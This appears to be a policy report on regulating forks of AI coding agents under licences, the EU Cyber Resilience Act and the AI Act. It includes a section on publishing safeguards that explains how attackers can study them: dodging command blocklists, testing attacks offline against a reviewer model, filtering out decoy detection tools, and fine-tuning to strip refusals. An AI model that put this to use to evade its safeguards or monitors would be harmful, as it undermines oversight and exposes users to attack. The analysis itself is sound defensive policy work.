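To enforce a behavioural rule, the owner has to discover the breach and identify who is responsible before terminating the licence and suing. US courts have accepted since *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. It is less certain that copyright protects a model's parameters, which a training program produces. If it doesn't, the owner might have only a contract claim, and only against people who accepted the contract.

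No court seems to have enforced a RAIL licence's behavioural rules. The rules probably have the most effect on companies whose lawyers read licences before a product launch. They do little to stop an anonymous person from removing a model's refusals.

Behavioural rules in a licence also have drawbacks for open projects. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. A coding tool under such a licence might lose contributors and be harder to combine with other open-source code.

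### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law puts duties on companies that sell modified software, whatever the licence allows. The Cyber Resilience Act, which takes effect in stages, covers most software on the EU market, including programs that people download and install.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One is a vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, and the other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. For an exploited vulnerability, the deadlines are:

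1. an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it;
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

They must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. These duties apply even to products that were on sale before the law took effect.

Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. They would apply to the small company in the earlier invented example, which forked a coding agent, switched its sandbox off by default and took four months to adopt a security fix. The company sells the fork under its own name, so it is the manufacturer and can't refer complaints to the upstream project. It would have to assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and make its default settings secure.

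The law doesn't mention sandboxes, so the company could argue that its risk assessment justifies leaving this one off. That argument would be hard to make if customers often opened strangers' projects. The four-month delay would also be hard to defend, because manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout the product's support period. That period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for a shorter time. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

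A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Fixes would then travel from forks to upstream, as well as the usual way from upstream to forks.

Under a separate rule, a reseller who substantially modifies a finished product takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. The duties cover the modified part, or the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

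#### How the law treats open-source projects

The law does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free fork has none of these duties, and neither does someone who contributes code to another person's project. The developer of free-code, the copy of Claude Code with fewer safeguards, would probably have had none either if the project made no money.

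Being free isn't enough for a tool to qualify, however. A company that gives away a coding agent to sell access to its models is probably acting commercially.

The law has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations (typically foundations) that provide lasting support for open-source projects intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and incidents, but they don't face fines. The article that sets out their duties applies from December 2027.

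The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of the product itself, so it can apply to sandboxes, trust prompts and slow updates. It doesn't require a coding agent to refuse when its user asks for help attacking someone else.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk.

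A company doesn't become a model provider just by forking a harness and connecting it to an existing model, but it might if it trains the model further. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the indicative threshold for becoming a provider is using more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. The company's duties then cover only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the full set of provider duties applies.

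A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. Suppose a model uses 30 billion parameters per token and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 9 × 10²³. Now suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 coding transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, or 250 million tokens:

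6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10⁸) = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

The company is below the threshold by a factor of 20,000, but fine-tuning of this size could still weaken the model's refusals. Someone who wanted to remove them might need far fewer transcripts. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of whether a modification has damaged a safeguard.

### Whether to publish safeguards

The law lets developers keep most details of their safeguards secret. When developers publish those details, others can adopt the work. Hermes's developers adopted Codex's reviewer, and Pi's developers adopted Anthropic's sandbox software. Outsiders can also check published code without waiting for a leak. Barbaste and colleagues mention Rombaut's study of thirteen open-source harnesses, which excluded Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source.

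The argument for secrecy is that attackers can study a published safeguard too. They can read Hermes's list of dangerous commands and choose one that isn't on it. With a published reviewer policy and access to the same model, they can test an attack thousands of times on their own computer, where no provider will see the failed attempts. Secrecy may also preserve a company's lead over rivals, but then the rivals' users go without the protection.

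Secrecy helps some safeguards more than others. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A sandbox can meet this standard because the operating system blocks a forbidden file whether or not the attacker has read the rules. Detection methods depend more on secrecy. Anthropic's decoy tools, for example, became easier to filter out once the leak revealed them. A developer could therefore publish the sandbox, the approval code and test results for the reviewer, but keep private the exact signals it uses to detect abuse.

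When upstream developers of an open-source tool publish a security fix, anyone can compare the old and new code, work out the flaw and attack forks that haven't adopted the fix. The longer a fork takes to adopt it, the more time attackers have. Upstream developers can't solve this by hiding the fix, because the forks' developers would then be unable to copy it.

Linux distributors, who face the same problem, have a private mailing list where they can learn of serious flaws up to two weeks before the public does. No similar list seems to exist for forks of coding agents.
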